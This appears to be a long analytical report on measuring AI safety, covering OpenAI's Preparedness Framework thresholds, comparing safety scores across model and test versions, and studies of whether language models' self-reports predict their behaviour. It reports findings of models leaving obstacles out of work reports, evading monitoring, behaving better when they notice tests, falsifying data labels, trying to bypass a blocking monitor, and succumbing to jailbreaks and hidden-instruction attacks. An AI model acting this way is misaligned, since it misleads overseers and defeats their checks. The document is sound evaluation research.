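OpenAI decides which risks to track, where the thresholds are, how to test for them and whether the safeguards are sufficient. The most serious consequence is that a risk without a threshold can't trigger any action. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, April 2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that it would address it through other policies, such as banning the use of its products for political campaigning. But harmful manipulation is one of the four risks in the EU Code, so a developer that follows the Code can't leave it out.

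OpenAI can also change the rules. Its framework allows it to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must then announce the change publicly, find that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the whole framework, just as its models were approaching or reaching the Critical level. Experience with such models is a good reason to revise the framework, but a company that moves a threshold when its models reach it will struggle to persuade outsiders that the threshold meant much.

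The timing of a rating matters too. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and restarted its large training run on 28 August. Four days later, in a single announcement, it rated Astra Critical and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. There was therefore little development left to halt by the time the commitment to halt it at Critical formally applied. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from 2025, makes a similar main complaint, that the framework isn't much of a commitment without a stated level of assurance.

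Still, OpenAI wrote down the Critical threshold for cybersecurity more than a year before Astra reached it, and then applied the threshold to its own flagship model. Outsiders can compare the published evidence with that wording, which they could not do with a composite score whose formula the company had not published.

### Risks that interact or add up

Separate thresholds can miss dangers that arise from a combination of capabilities. For example, OpenAI recognises in its framework that a model which is good at hacking and can work for a long time without supervision might get round the company's monitoring, which would weaken its control over every other risk. The framework therefore adds a rule that if a model has this kind of autonomy and is High in any tracked category, the potential response is to require a report on safeguards against misalignment.

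An average doesn't account well for interactions either. Suppose a model attempts something forbidden in 1% of tasks and the monitors miss 1% of attempts, so one task in 10,000 ends in an undetected attempt. If both rates double, undetected attempts become four times as common, but the average of the two rates only doubles, from 1% to 2%. To measure the combined effect, an evaluator has to test the model and its monitors together.

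Many moderate risks can also add up to a high overall risk without any of them exceeding its own limit. If ten independent risks each have a 2% chance of causing severe harm in a year, and the limit for each is 3%, all ten pass, but the chance of at least one severe harm is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. This is the best argument for the EU Code's second test.

Overall risk in this sense differs from an average score. If the developer adds an eleventh risk with a probability of zero, the average falls from 2% to 1.8%, while the chance of severe harm stays at 18%. Unlike refusal rates and letter grades, probabilities of similar harms can be combined without choosing weights. But they are hard to estimate, because there is no long record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate.

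GPT-6.2 is an example of several smaller warnings appearing together. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes OpenAI's findings that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work, and that resistance to jailbreaks had worsened before OpenAI adjusted the models. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing that it was being tested, and was better at evading monitoring in some tests. None of these findings belongs to a tracked category with its own threshold. OpenAI published them, and the framework requires its safeguards to hold up against a model's ability to undermine them. But OpenAI removed the "low" and "medium" levels from the framework in 2025 because they played no part in its decisions, so the framework has no formal point at which several moderate problems together require action.

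### Thresholds first, ranking second

As Lonkar concluded, an evaluator may still use a composite score to rank systems that have met every separate limit. The table illustrates this with the open dashboard's scores for the four highest-ranked companies. Higher scores are safer, and the overall score is the plain average of the four risk scores.

| Company | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Cyber | Loss of control | Manipulation | Overall |
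|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 85.7 | 73.3 | 75.4 | 59.8 | 73.5 |
| OpenAI | 82.4 | 67.9 | 64.4 | 55.4 | 67.5 |
| xAI | 65.4 | 71.2 | 60.2 | 41.4 | 59.6 |
| Z.ai | 62.8 | 61.1 | 65.0 | 48.1 | 59.3 |

xAI's overall score is just above Z.ai's. If a buyer requires a score of at least 45 for each risk, xAI is excluded because of its manipulation score, and the buyer ranks only Anthropic, OpenAI and Z.ai. Compensatory masking is still possible among these three, but it can't hide a score below 45.

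The limit of 45 is only an illustration, and changing it can change the result. At 40, xAI passes and ranks ahead of Z.ai again, while at 50 neither company passes. Setting a real limit would require evidence about how much harm a given score allows, which may differ between risks.

A developer deciding whether to release one finished model needs to know whether that model is acceptable, which doesn't require a ranking. Rankings are more useful to a buyer choosing between products, or to a developer choosing between versions of a model. If no version passes, the ranking shows only which one failed least badly, and the developer should keep working on all of them or release none.

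## Comparing safety results across model versions and test versions

Developers also compare each new model with their older ones to see whether their systems are getting safer. OpenAI set up a web page for such comparisons in May 2025. The page, *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), explains that OpenAI's system cards describe a model's results at launch, whereas the hub lets the company publish results on an ongoing basis. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* reported that OpenAI should update the page regularly.

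The hub covered four areas. Sixteen months later, OpenAI still reported on all four in its system card for GPT-6 Astra, but with different tests.

| Area | Tests in May 2025 | Tests in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden content | A standard set of requests and a harder one | Difficult conversations based on real use |
| Jailbreaks | An academic benchmark and prompts from human testers | Prompts written by attacker models, and attackers that adapt during a conversation |
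| Factual errors | Two sets of short factual questions | Conversations in which users had reported an error |
| Conflicting instructions | Collected examples of conflicting messages | Attacks generated by an automated tester called GPT-Red |

OpenAI says it replaces tests mainly because of saturation. When nearly every model passes a test, the results can't show which model is safer. OpenAI dropped its standard tests of forbidden content for this reason, and later dropped two tests of prompt injection.

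The new tests can saturate quickly too. OpenAI introduced its GPT-Red tests with GPT-5.6 in July 2026. By September, the share of hidden-instruction attacks that failed had risen from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. Near the top of a scale, a model's failure rate shows progress more clearly than its pass rate. Here the pass rate rose by only 3.6 points, but the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about one-eighteenth of what it was.

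A saturated test doesn't mean the problem is solved. Gray Swan tried 1,810 selected attacks on the same two models and estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% of the time against Astra, so a later model could still do much better.

### One test across five models

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives a longer series of scores for forbidden content. The test uses conversations that earlier models tended to handle badly, and the score is the percentage of answers that don't break OpenAI's rules. The table shows the main model of each release. The bottom row is an unweighted average, which OpenAI does not publish.

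| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 95.5 | 97.5 | 97.1 | 94.0 | 93.4 |
| Nonviolent wrongdoing | 99.0 | 99.3 | 100 | 98.7 | 98.7 |
| Extremism | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92.5 | 96.2 |
| Hate | 80.8 | 92.7 | 94.3 | 100 | 98.2 |
| Self-harm | 92.6 | 96.1 | 98.7 | 91.7 | 94.5 |
| Gore | 80.0 | 87.7 | 83.1 | 80.0 | 70.8 |
| Sexual content | 93.3 | 94.0 | 93.3 | 94.4 | 94.8 |
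| Sexual content involving minors | 91.6 | 94.8 | 96.6 | 93.8 | 97.3 |
| Average | 91.6 | 95.3 | 95.4 | 93.1 | 93.0 |

The average score hardly changed from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, although the gore score fell by 9.2 points and the scores in four other categories rose. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the average rose by 1.4 points, but only because the hate score rose so much. Without that category, the average fell from 93.1 to 92.2.

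OpenAI doesn't state how many conversations each category contains, but the gore scores of all seven models in the card match whole numbers of conversations out of 65. If there are 65, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on six more of them than GPT-5.5 did. The 95% confidence interval for Sol's score would then run from about 59% to 80%, so the drop from GPT-5.5 could be chance. But GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, which the card also covers, scored 60.0% and 58.5%, which makes a real decline in the GPT-5.6 family more likely. OpenAI names gore as the exception to an otherwise similar performance.

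By the same reasoning, the extremism set probably has 53 conversations. The fall from 100% to 92.5% would then come from just four of them.

These scores can be compared with each other because they come from the same test and OpenAI published them together. OpenAI warns against comparing them with scores from earlier cards, since its policies, judges and data change. In this card, for example, it merged the harassment category into the hate category.

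### How a new mix of items can hide a decline

Suppose a developer tests its old model on 80 easy items and 20 hard ones. It then tests the next model on a revised version with 95 easy items and 5 hard ones.

| | Old model, old test | New model, revised test |
|---|---|---|
| Easy items | 80 items, 95% passed | 95 items, 94% passed |
| Hard items | 20 items, 50% passed | 5 items, 45% passed |
| Total | 86% | 91.6% |

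The new model does worse on both kinds of item, yet its total is 5.6 points higher. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that appears in every group reverses in the combined data.

The developer can separate the two effects by applying the old mix to the new model's results, which gives 0.8 × 94 + 0.2 × 45 = 84.2. The change of model therefore lowered the score by 1.8 points, and the easier mix raised it by about 7.4.

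A developer could cause this without intending to mislead anyone, for example by removing hard items because their grading was faulty. When a test is saturated, the developer usually adds harder items instead, and a model that has improved on every kind of item may then get a lower total than the one before it.

### Tests built from old failures

A developer's choice of test items can also favour the new model. Suppose two equally safe models, one old and one new, each refuse 90% of a large pool of attacks, and their failures are unrelated. If the developer keeps only the attacks that succeeded against the old model, that model scores 0% on the resulting test, while the new one still scores 90%.

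OpenAI's newer jailbreak test has a milder form of this problem, because OpenAI had attacker models write prompts meant to defeat its earlier models. The table shows the percentage of attacks each model refused in three of the five categories.

| Category | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5 | 5.8 | 97.3 | 85.8 | 73.8 |
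| Violence, severe | 38.0 | 48.3 | 98.3 | 90.5 | 89.3 |
| Cyber | 57.0 | 59.0 | 91.5 | 79.8 | 87.5 |

OpenAI acknowledges that the older models' low scores are expected because the prompts were aimed at those models. On high-risk biology, it reports 95% confidence intervals of 3.6% to 8.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 95.6% to 98.7% for Astra. These intervals account for chance in which prompts were included, but not for the bias from aiming them at older models, so the true improvement is probably smaller than 91 points.

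Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to train Astra. This is a good check on whether Astra only learned to recognise one attacker's style, but it doesn't remove the bias against the older models. Attacks aimed at Astra would give a fairer comparison if OpenAI also ran them on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The prompt set may be more useful for testing later models. Astra's high scores leave little room for improvement, but if OpenAI reuses the same prompts, a fall in jailbreak resistance should be easy to see.

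### Changes in scoring

A model's score can also change because the judge's error rate changes. Suppose a model gives an overconfident answer once in 1,000 replies, and an automated judge wrongly flags 5 good replies in every 1,000. The reported rate of overconfidence is about 0.6%. If the next model writes in a different style and the judge wrongly flags 10 in 1,000, the reported rate rises to 1.1%, although overconfidence is no more common.

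OpenAI suspected a similar problem with GPT-5.5. According to Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *GPT 5.5*, tests based on ordinary ChatGPT use showed more overconfident answers and more cases of the model pretending to be human. OpenAI thought the judge might be wrongly flagging more of the new model's answers, and planned to investigate. Mowshowitz replied that a developer should assume the worst until it has investigated. That is sensible for a release decision, but a published series should also show the score after people have checked a sample of the flagged answers.

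The same issue affects the behavioural audits in Anthropic's system cards, in which one AI model questions another in simulated situations and a third grades the conversations. If Anthropic used a better auditor, an old model could get a worse score because the auditor found more of its faults. Auditing the old model again with the new auditor would show how much of the change in score came from the auditor.

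Whether a score rises or falls can depend on the scoring rule. HealthBench Professional tests answers to health questions from clinicians. Long answers tend to score higher because they cover more of the points on the marking sheet, so OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
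| Average length in characters | 3,228 | 1,573 |
| Score before adjustment | 64.1 | 59.5 |
| Adjustment for length | −3.6 | +1.3 |
| Score after adjustment | 60.5 | 60.8 |

GPT-6 Sol lost 4.6 points by the first measure and gained 0.3 by the second. Both figures are accurate, but a series that switched measures between these models would be meaningless. OpenAI avoids this by publishing both scores and the lengths.

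### Changes in the model's settings

OpenAI placed its models in simulated workplaces and counted how often they caused harm that nobody had asked for, such as an unauthorised payment. It ran the test with and without a policy on when the model should ask the user for approval.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Without the policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| With the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Astra improves on Sol by 15.4 points without the policy and by 5.0 points with it. The 5.0-point gain is more relevant to ordinary users, who get the policy by default, while the 15.4-point gain is better evidence of what training achieved. Comparing Sol without the policy to Astra with it would mix the effects of training and the policy.

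In OpenAI's tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models did better in one jailbreak scenario with reasoning turned off than with it on. A developer that changed the default reasoning setting between releases could therefore change the score without retraining the model.

A model's name may not identify what an evaluator tested, either. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity organisation SecureBio describes testing whether the model would help someone evade the screening of biological orders. An early variant without the external classifiers rarely refused. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request. All the variants with full production safeguards also refused every request. A table could therefore accurately list the refusal rate for "GPT-6.2 Astra" as near zero or 100%, depending on the variant tested.

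### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave better because it has noticed that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the runs in which it doesn't notice the test, and never in the others. If it notices the test 27.7% of the time, it misbehaves in 3.6% of all runs. If its successor notices 41.1% of the time and is otherwise the same, the rate falls to 2.9%.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.5 mentioned being evaluated in 27.7% of samples and Astra in 41.1%, at the same reasoning level. At the highest reasoning level, Astra did so in 50.6%. Apollo therefore considers Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence about its alignment.

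But this level of test awareness can't explain every improvement. In one of Apollo's scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000, a rate about 200 times lower. If Astra were no more honest than Sol and behaved well only when it noticed the test, it would have had to notice in nearly every run, usually without mentioning it in its reasoning.

OpenAI checked for this effect in the simulation of internal coding tasks described earlier. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model showed awareness, Astra got about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks. Expressed awareness therefore doesn't explain the gain, but this check can't rule out awareness that didn't appear in the models' reasoning.

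A steady score can also be misleading. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more awareness of being tested than GPT-6 Astra but did about as well on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz argues that the similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground. He could be right, as the earlier example shows. If the successor noticed 41.1% of tests and its overall rate of misbehaviour stayed at 3.6%, it would have to misbehave in 6.1% of the runs where it didn't notice the test, up from 5%. Whether this happened depends on how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, which we can't tell from the scores alone.

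### Linking two versions of a test

An evaluator who revises a test can still link the old and new results by using items that appear in both versions or models tested on both.

Suppose an old model passes 80% of an old test and a new model passes 78% of a new one. The two tests share 40 items, of which the old model passes 30 (75%) and the new model passes 34 (85%). The total fell by 2 points even though the new model did 10 points better on the shared items, probably because the evaluator added harder items.

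With only 40 shared items, however, the margin of error on that 10-point gain is about 17 points either way, treating the two sets of results as independent. With 400 shared items, it would be about 5.5 points. The evaluator also has to keep the shared items out of training data, or the new model may pass them because it has already seen them. The item response model described earlier makes fuller use of shared items because it also accounts for how hard each one is.

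Linking by shared models instead means running the same model on both versions of a test. OpenAI did this with a test in which a safety monitor called Auto-review blocks a coding agent's command. A model fails if it tries to get round the block. OpenAI published the test in early September and updated it later that month.

| | First version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5% | 7.3% |
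| GPT-5.6 Luna | Not published | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 0% |

Luna's and Sol's failure rates differ by 3 percentage points on the same test version, but comparing Luna's 4.3% with Sol's original 5% would make the two seem almost equally likely to fail.

Sol's two results also allow a rough estimate of Luna's failure rate on the first version. If the update raised every model's failure rate in proportion, Luna's would have been 4.3 × 5 / 7.3, or about 2.9%. If it added the same number of points for every model, Luna's would have been 4.3 − 2.3, or 2.0%. One model tested on both versions can't show which assumption is right, and part of Sol's increase may be chance. Astra was also tested on both, but it doesn't help because it never failed on either. The best models for this comparison have a wide range of failure rates, and each fails some tests and passes others on both versions.

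Every link also adds uncertainty. In OpenAI's coding simulations, Astra got 34 serious flags to GPT-5.6 Sol's 73 on one set of tasks. On a second set, GPT-6 Sol got 42 to GPT-5.6 Sol's 66. Using GPT-5.6 Sol as the link, GPT-6 Sol's rate is about 1.4 times Astra's:

(42 / 66) / (34 / 73) ≈ 1.4

If the four counts are independent, the 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 2.4. Each new model is clearly or probably better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the link doesn't establish which of the two new models is safer.

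### Two linked series for capability

The best-known examples of linking measure capability, not safety. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks that cover different but overlapping groups of models. It gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

This is the item response formula with whole benchmarks in place of items. Suppose *a* is 1 on two benchmarks. On the first, an old model scores 50% and a middle one 88%, which puts the middle model 2 units higher. On the second, the middle model scores 50% and a new one 88%, which puts the new model another 2 units higher. The new model is therefore 4 units above the old one, although the two were not tested on the same benchmark. The formula predicts that the new model would score 98% on the first benchmark,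 so the series can continue after that benchmark is saturated.

The method assumes that one trait explains the results on all the benchmarks, which is more plausible for capability than for safety. If an evaluator linked an old refusal test to a new truthfulness test, the combined scores would form a smooth line but measure neither refusal nor truthfulness. Tracking safety over time requires a separate linked scale for each domain, such as refusal or resistance to prompt injection.

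Revising a test can change the result for a single model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 289 minutes on METR's original tasks and 320 minutes on a revised set.

The old model's result was 11% higher on the revised tasks, although the model itself had not become more capable. If a successor reached 350 minutes on those tasks, it would appear to have gained 21% over the old model's original result, but its gain on the same tasks would be only 9%. Because METR measured the old model again on the revised tasks, the two models can be compared correctly.

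### What developers should publish with a series

For readers to follow a safety result over time, a developer should publish these details with each score:

- the exact version of the model, its safeguards and its reasoning setting
- the versions of the test and the judge
- the score on unchanged items, separately from the total
- the number of items and runs, with a confidence interval
- the scores of earlier models on the new version of the test

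OpenAI already does some of this. It keeps a change log for its system cards. For example, the log records that OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench scores on 22 September after finding a mistake in the setup. OpenAI also retests older models, but usually in their latest versions, so the score for "GPT-5.5" in a new card may come from a slightly different model than the one it launched. A separate label for each version would let readers tell whether a score changed because OpenAI updated the old model or because the test changed.

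The number of runs matters most when a model never fails, because two results of zero failures can represent very different amounts of evidence. If a model has no failures in 100 independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With no failures in 10,000 independent runs, the limit is about 0.03%.

Rerunning older models is the most valuable of these steps, because it can reveal a change in the items, the judge or the settings even if nobody expected one. Before GPT-5.6, OpenAI changed its simulation of ChatGPT conversations so much that it could no longer check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5. But it ran GPT-5.5 through the new simulation too, so the comparison between the two models was still valid.

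Comparing results across test versions gets harder once a developer retires a model. If the developer has saved the old model's answers, a new judge can score them again, but there will be no answers to new test items. A developer should therefore run the old and new versions of a test side by side for at least one release before dropping the old one, and should do so before retiring the models whose results link the two versions.

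## What models say about themselves and how they respond in scenarios

Rerunning old models on every new version of a test means collecting thousands of answers. It would be much less work to use a questionnaire that asks each model how cautious it is, or how readily it gives in to a user who pushes back, and track the answers from one version to the next. This works only if a model's self-reports predict its behaviour. Several research groups have checked this by asking models about themselves and then giving them situations to respond to.

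### Turning a questionnaire into scenarios

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) built their scenarios from questionnaire statements, so that each self-report can be compared with behaviour on the same subject. They covered empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. They began with 260 statements from published questionnaires, in which people rate how far they agree with sentences such as "I am quick to express an opinion".

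Some of these statements, such as one about sweating when anxious, make no sense for a chatbot. The researchers dropped them and rewrote the others as advice. For example, a statement about putting oneself in the shoes of an annoying person became a recommendation that people do so. They kept 161 statements in the first version of the paper and 155 in the revised version.

A language model then wrote 16 scenarios for each statement, each describing a dilemma with two possible actions, one that fits the statement and one that goes against it. Psychologists call this format a situational judgement test. In one scenario, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their work schedule or savings, so booking is the impulsive choice.

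Three people reviewed each scenario, and a single objection removed it. In the first version of the paper, 2,357 of 2,576 scenarios passed this review. To check that the reviewers were paying attention, the researchers paired 100 scenarios with the wrong statements, and the rejection rate rose from 8% to 87%. For each scenario, ten people from a pool of 550 then chose the better action. All ten preferred to wait before booking the trip, while xAI's Grok 4 advised the user to book.

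The researchers gave each scenario to 25 models and collected 20 answers per model. The models answered in their own words, but the prompt limited them to two sentences and required them to recommend exactly one of the actions. Another model classified each answer by the action it recommended, and all 100 classifications the researchers checked were correct. A model's score on a scenario is the percentage of its answers that recommend the action showing the trait, so a model that recommends the impulsive action in 12 of its 20 answers scores 60%.

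Most models gave the same advice more than 90% of the time, even when people disagreed almost evenly about a scenario. Scores as moderate as 60% were rare. Asking about the same scenario 20 times therefore adds little information about a model's general tendency, so an evaluator needs many different scenarios.

### Self-reports against recommendations

The researchers also asked the models to rate their agreement with the rewritten statements. They compared these ratings with the models' behaviour in scenarios where fewer than 70% of people agreed on the better action. Scenarios with an obviously right action are less informative, because a model may recommend that action whatever its usual tendency.

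All 25 models rated their own impulsiveness below 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. Self-ratings also often failed to predict which models would score higher on a trait. The relationship between self-ratings and scores was even weaker when the analysis included all the scenarios.

Taubenfeld and colleagues then looked at each model separately, to see whether it behaved more in line with the statements it agreed with most. The results were inconsistent. For several traits the relationship was negative, so the more strongly a model agreed with a statement, the less it generally supported it in the scenarios. They caution that this mainly indicates a lack of predictive power, not a stable inverse relationship that an evaluator could use. They plot the results but don't state correlations in the text, so the size of the gap is hard to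 compare with other studies.

The finding on impulsiveness is less striking than it sounds. Because of how the researchers selected the scenarios, people also favoured the impulsive action between 30% and 70% of the time. Someone who sincerely believes in thinking before acting could still recommend the quick option in half of a set of close dilemmas. There is also no reason to expect a rating of 4 to correspond to a score of 50%. The failure to predict which models score higher is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on matching the two scales.

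The scores also depend on instructing the model to choose. Without that instruction, most models' answers described both actions as possible. The scores therefore describe what a user gets by insisting on a clear answer. They also concern advice, not choices that a model must carry out itself.

### General principles and particular cases

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared the principles that models endorse with the choices they make in particular cases. They wrote 23 general questions, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and asked each in 11 wordings. The share of answers that favour a principle is the model's stated preference. They then asked 124 questions about specific situations, about five for each general question. The share of choices that fit the principle is the model's revealed preference.

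The deviation is the absolute difference between the two shares. If a model endorses a principle in 9 of 11 wordings and follows it in 5 of 10 situations, the deviation is |0.5 − 0.818|, or about 0.32.

| Type of preference | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 0.241 | 0.423 |
| Risk | 0.466 | 0.260 |
| Equality and fairness | 0.203 | 0.248 |
| Reciprocity | 0.617 | 0.288 |
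| Other | 0.321 | 0.632 |
| Overall | 0.371 | 0.355 |

The models have nearly equal overall results but differ considerably in most categories. GPT-4.1 deviated more than twice as much as Gemini on reciprocity (how people return good or bad treatment), while Gemini deviated much more on moral dilemmas. The overall average is therefore of little use to someone choosing a model for negotiations.

Part of each deviation is noise. Because the measure ignores the sign, errors in opposite directions don't cancel. With this many questions, a model that answered at random would have an average deviation of about 0.2, so the results on fairness are weak evidence of any gap.

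A deviation doesn't always mean a model broke its own principle. GPT-4.1 accepted sacrificing one life to save five. It then chose to swerve a car into one person to save five pedestrians, but not into two. Gu and colleagues count the refusal to hit two as a deviation, although the model had only endorsed sacrificing one.

Another general question was whether people value looks over money in a partner. In the matching situations, GPT-4.1 picked the better-looking partner when playing a man called Peter and the richer one when playing a woman called Kate. This is useful evidence of a gender stereotype, but the general question was about how people behave, not the model's own values.

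Gu and colleagues also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet but left it out of the comparison. It gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions on average, even though the researchers had asked it to choose.

### Letting a model stay neutral

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested how much the measured gap depends on whether a model may decline to choose. They used 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. To measure stated preferences, they asked 24 models which value in every possible pair should take priority, wording each question five ways.

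To measure revealed preferences, the researchers gave the models 3,000 dilemmas with two possible actions, each supported by certain values. A choice counts as a win for the values behind the chosen action and a loss for those behind the other. A chess-style rating system converts these results into a ranking of the 16 values. The researchers then calculated the Spearman correlation between each model's stated and revealed rankings, with and without the options "equal" and "it depends".

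| Questions about values | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Must choose | Must choose | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May stay neutral | Must choose | Much higher in general; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May stay neutral | May stay neutral | Near zero or negative for many models |

The first two rows use the same Llama choices in the dilemmas and differ only in the questionnaire's answer options, but the correlation rises from about 0.2 to 0.7. Mahajan and colleagues explain that a model forced to choose between two values it ranks about equally gives a nearly arbitrary answer, which makes its stated ranking less clear. Allowing neutral answers removes these weak comparisons.

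Neutral answers can also leave very little data. Sixteen values make 240 ordered pairs, which become 1,200 questions when each pair is asked in five wordings. A model that stays neutral on 98% of them gives only 24 usable answers, and each value appears in about three. The share of neutral answers to these questions ranged from 48% to 100%, and the researchers excluded only models above 99%. For the most neutral models that remain, a few answers could change the stated ranking considerably.

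A model that answers "it depends" to both the general question and the dilemma is being consistent, but the calculation leaves out both answers. The low correlations in the bottom row therefore don't show that models contradict themselves. Mahajan and colleagues recommend including neutral answers in the analysis. Publishing the share of neutral answers beside the correlation would be a simple first step.

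The choice of answer options can change whether models seem to become more consistent as they become more capable. Among 16 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the correlation between capability and agreement of stated and revealed rankings was 0.58 when only the questionnaire allowed neutral answers. With the other two combinations of options, the correlations were −0.2 and −0.04, neither distinguishable from zero.

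Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking into its instructions and told it to follow that ranking strictly in the dilemmas. This seldom improved agreement and often reduced it, including for all the Claude models, so the gap can't come only from models lacking access to their earlier answers.

### Why many acts are easier to predict than one

People's general attitudes also predict single acts poorly. In 1974, the psychologists Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen reported that attitudes towards religion predicted any one religious act poorly but predicted the sum of many such acts much better. In 1979, Seymour Epstein followed people over many days and found that their behaviour on one day was a poor predictor of their behaviour on another, but averages over many days were much more stable.

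A single act depends on many things besides a person's disposition. Someone generous may give nothing to a street collector because they are late for a train. Over many occasions, these accidents partly cancel out while the disposition remains. The Spearman-Brown formula shows how much this helps:

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here *r* is the average correlation between situations and *k* is the number of situations combined. If *r* is only 0.2, combining 20 situations gives 20 × 0.2 / (1 + 19 × 0.2), or 4 / 4.8, which is about 0.83.

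| Situations combined | Reliability when r = 0.2 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 0.93 |

The formula follows from splitting the variance. If two situations correlate at 0.2, the disposition accounts for 20% of the variance in each, and the other 80% is specific to the situation. Averaging 20 situations leaves the 20% unchanged and divides the 80% by 20, to 4%. The disposition then accounts for 20 parts in 24, or 83%, of the variance in the average. Gringras's coefficient in the scaffolding experiment follows the same logic, with separate terms for benchmarks and scaffolds.

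Low reliability also makes a real link between self-report and behaviour look weaker than it is. Suppose an error-free self-report correlates at 0.5 with a disposition. Its expected correlation with behaviour is 0.5 multiplied by the square root of the behaviour measure's reliability. That gives 0.22 for one situation and 0.46 for an average of 20 situations. A weak correlation with a single act is therefore poor evidence that self-reports are useless.

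*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) estimates the reliability of averaging scores from different AI judges and from repeated runs of one judge. Five judges from different model families correlated at 0.565 on average, which gives their combined score a reliability of roughly 0.84 to 0.87. Repeated runs of one judge correlated at 0.924, which gives a reliability of 0.984 for five runs. The higher figure shows only that the judge's scores are repeatable. If that judge always prefers long answers, averaging its five scores won't remove the preference.

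### Does averaging help with models?

If the human result also held for models, self-reports should predict a model's behaviour well once an evaluator has averaged enough of that behaviour. Contreras (2026) comes close to testing this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. Contreras wrote 300 questions about typical chatbot behaviour, such as adding needless disclaimers, and asked each of 25 models every question 30 times. Factor analysis grouped 100 of the questions into five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

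Each model then answered 20 ordinary prompts five times. People rated a sample of these answers on the five traits, with a median of 37 ratings per model. The questionnaire and behaviour scores were therefore both averages of many observations.

The self-reports were highly consistent, with reliabilities of at least 0.93, but their average correlation with the human ratings was 0.09 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18). Contreras also estimated what the correlations would be if both measures were perfectly reliable, which is the most that further averaging could achieve. These estimates were between −0.18 and 0.26 for four of the traits and 0.71 for verbosity. The uncorrected correlation for verbosity was 0.40, and its interval includes zero.

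Guardedness, meaning caution and a tendency to refuse, is the trait that matters most for safety. People rated it more reliably than any other trait, but their ratings had a correlation of −0.14 with the models' self-reports. Llama 4 Maverick rated itself slightly less guarded than the average model, while people rated it much more guarded. With only 25 models, the results for single traits are uncertain, but they don't support replacing a refusal test with a questionnaire.

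Averaging can therefore make a model's self-report very reliable without making it accurate. Epstein's result depends on a stable disposition that shows up across occasions, and a self-report predicts average behaviour only if it reflects the same disposition. A model may have learned to describe itself in one consistent way and behave in another.

### More specific questions, and separate conversations

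The questionnaires may be too general. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that even in people, broad personality traits rarely correlate above about 0.20 with specific behaviour, while intentions to do a specific thing correlate with doing it at about 0.47. They gave 11 models questionnaires about both traits and intentions, along with four tasks: a card game that involves risk, and tests of sycophancy, honesty about confidence, and implicit bias. For each model, they varied settings such as the system prompt and checked whether behaviour changed along with the self-report.

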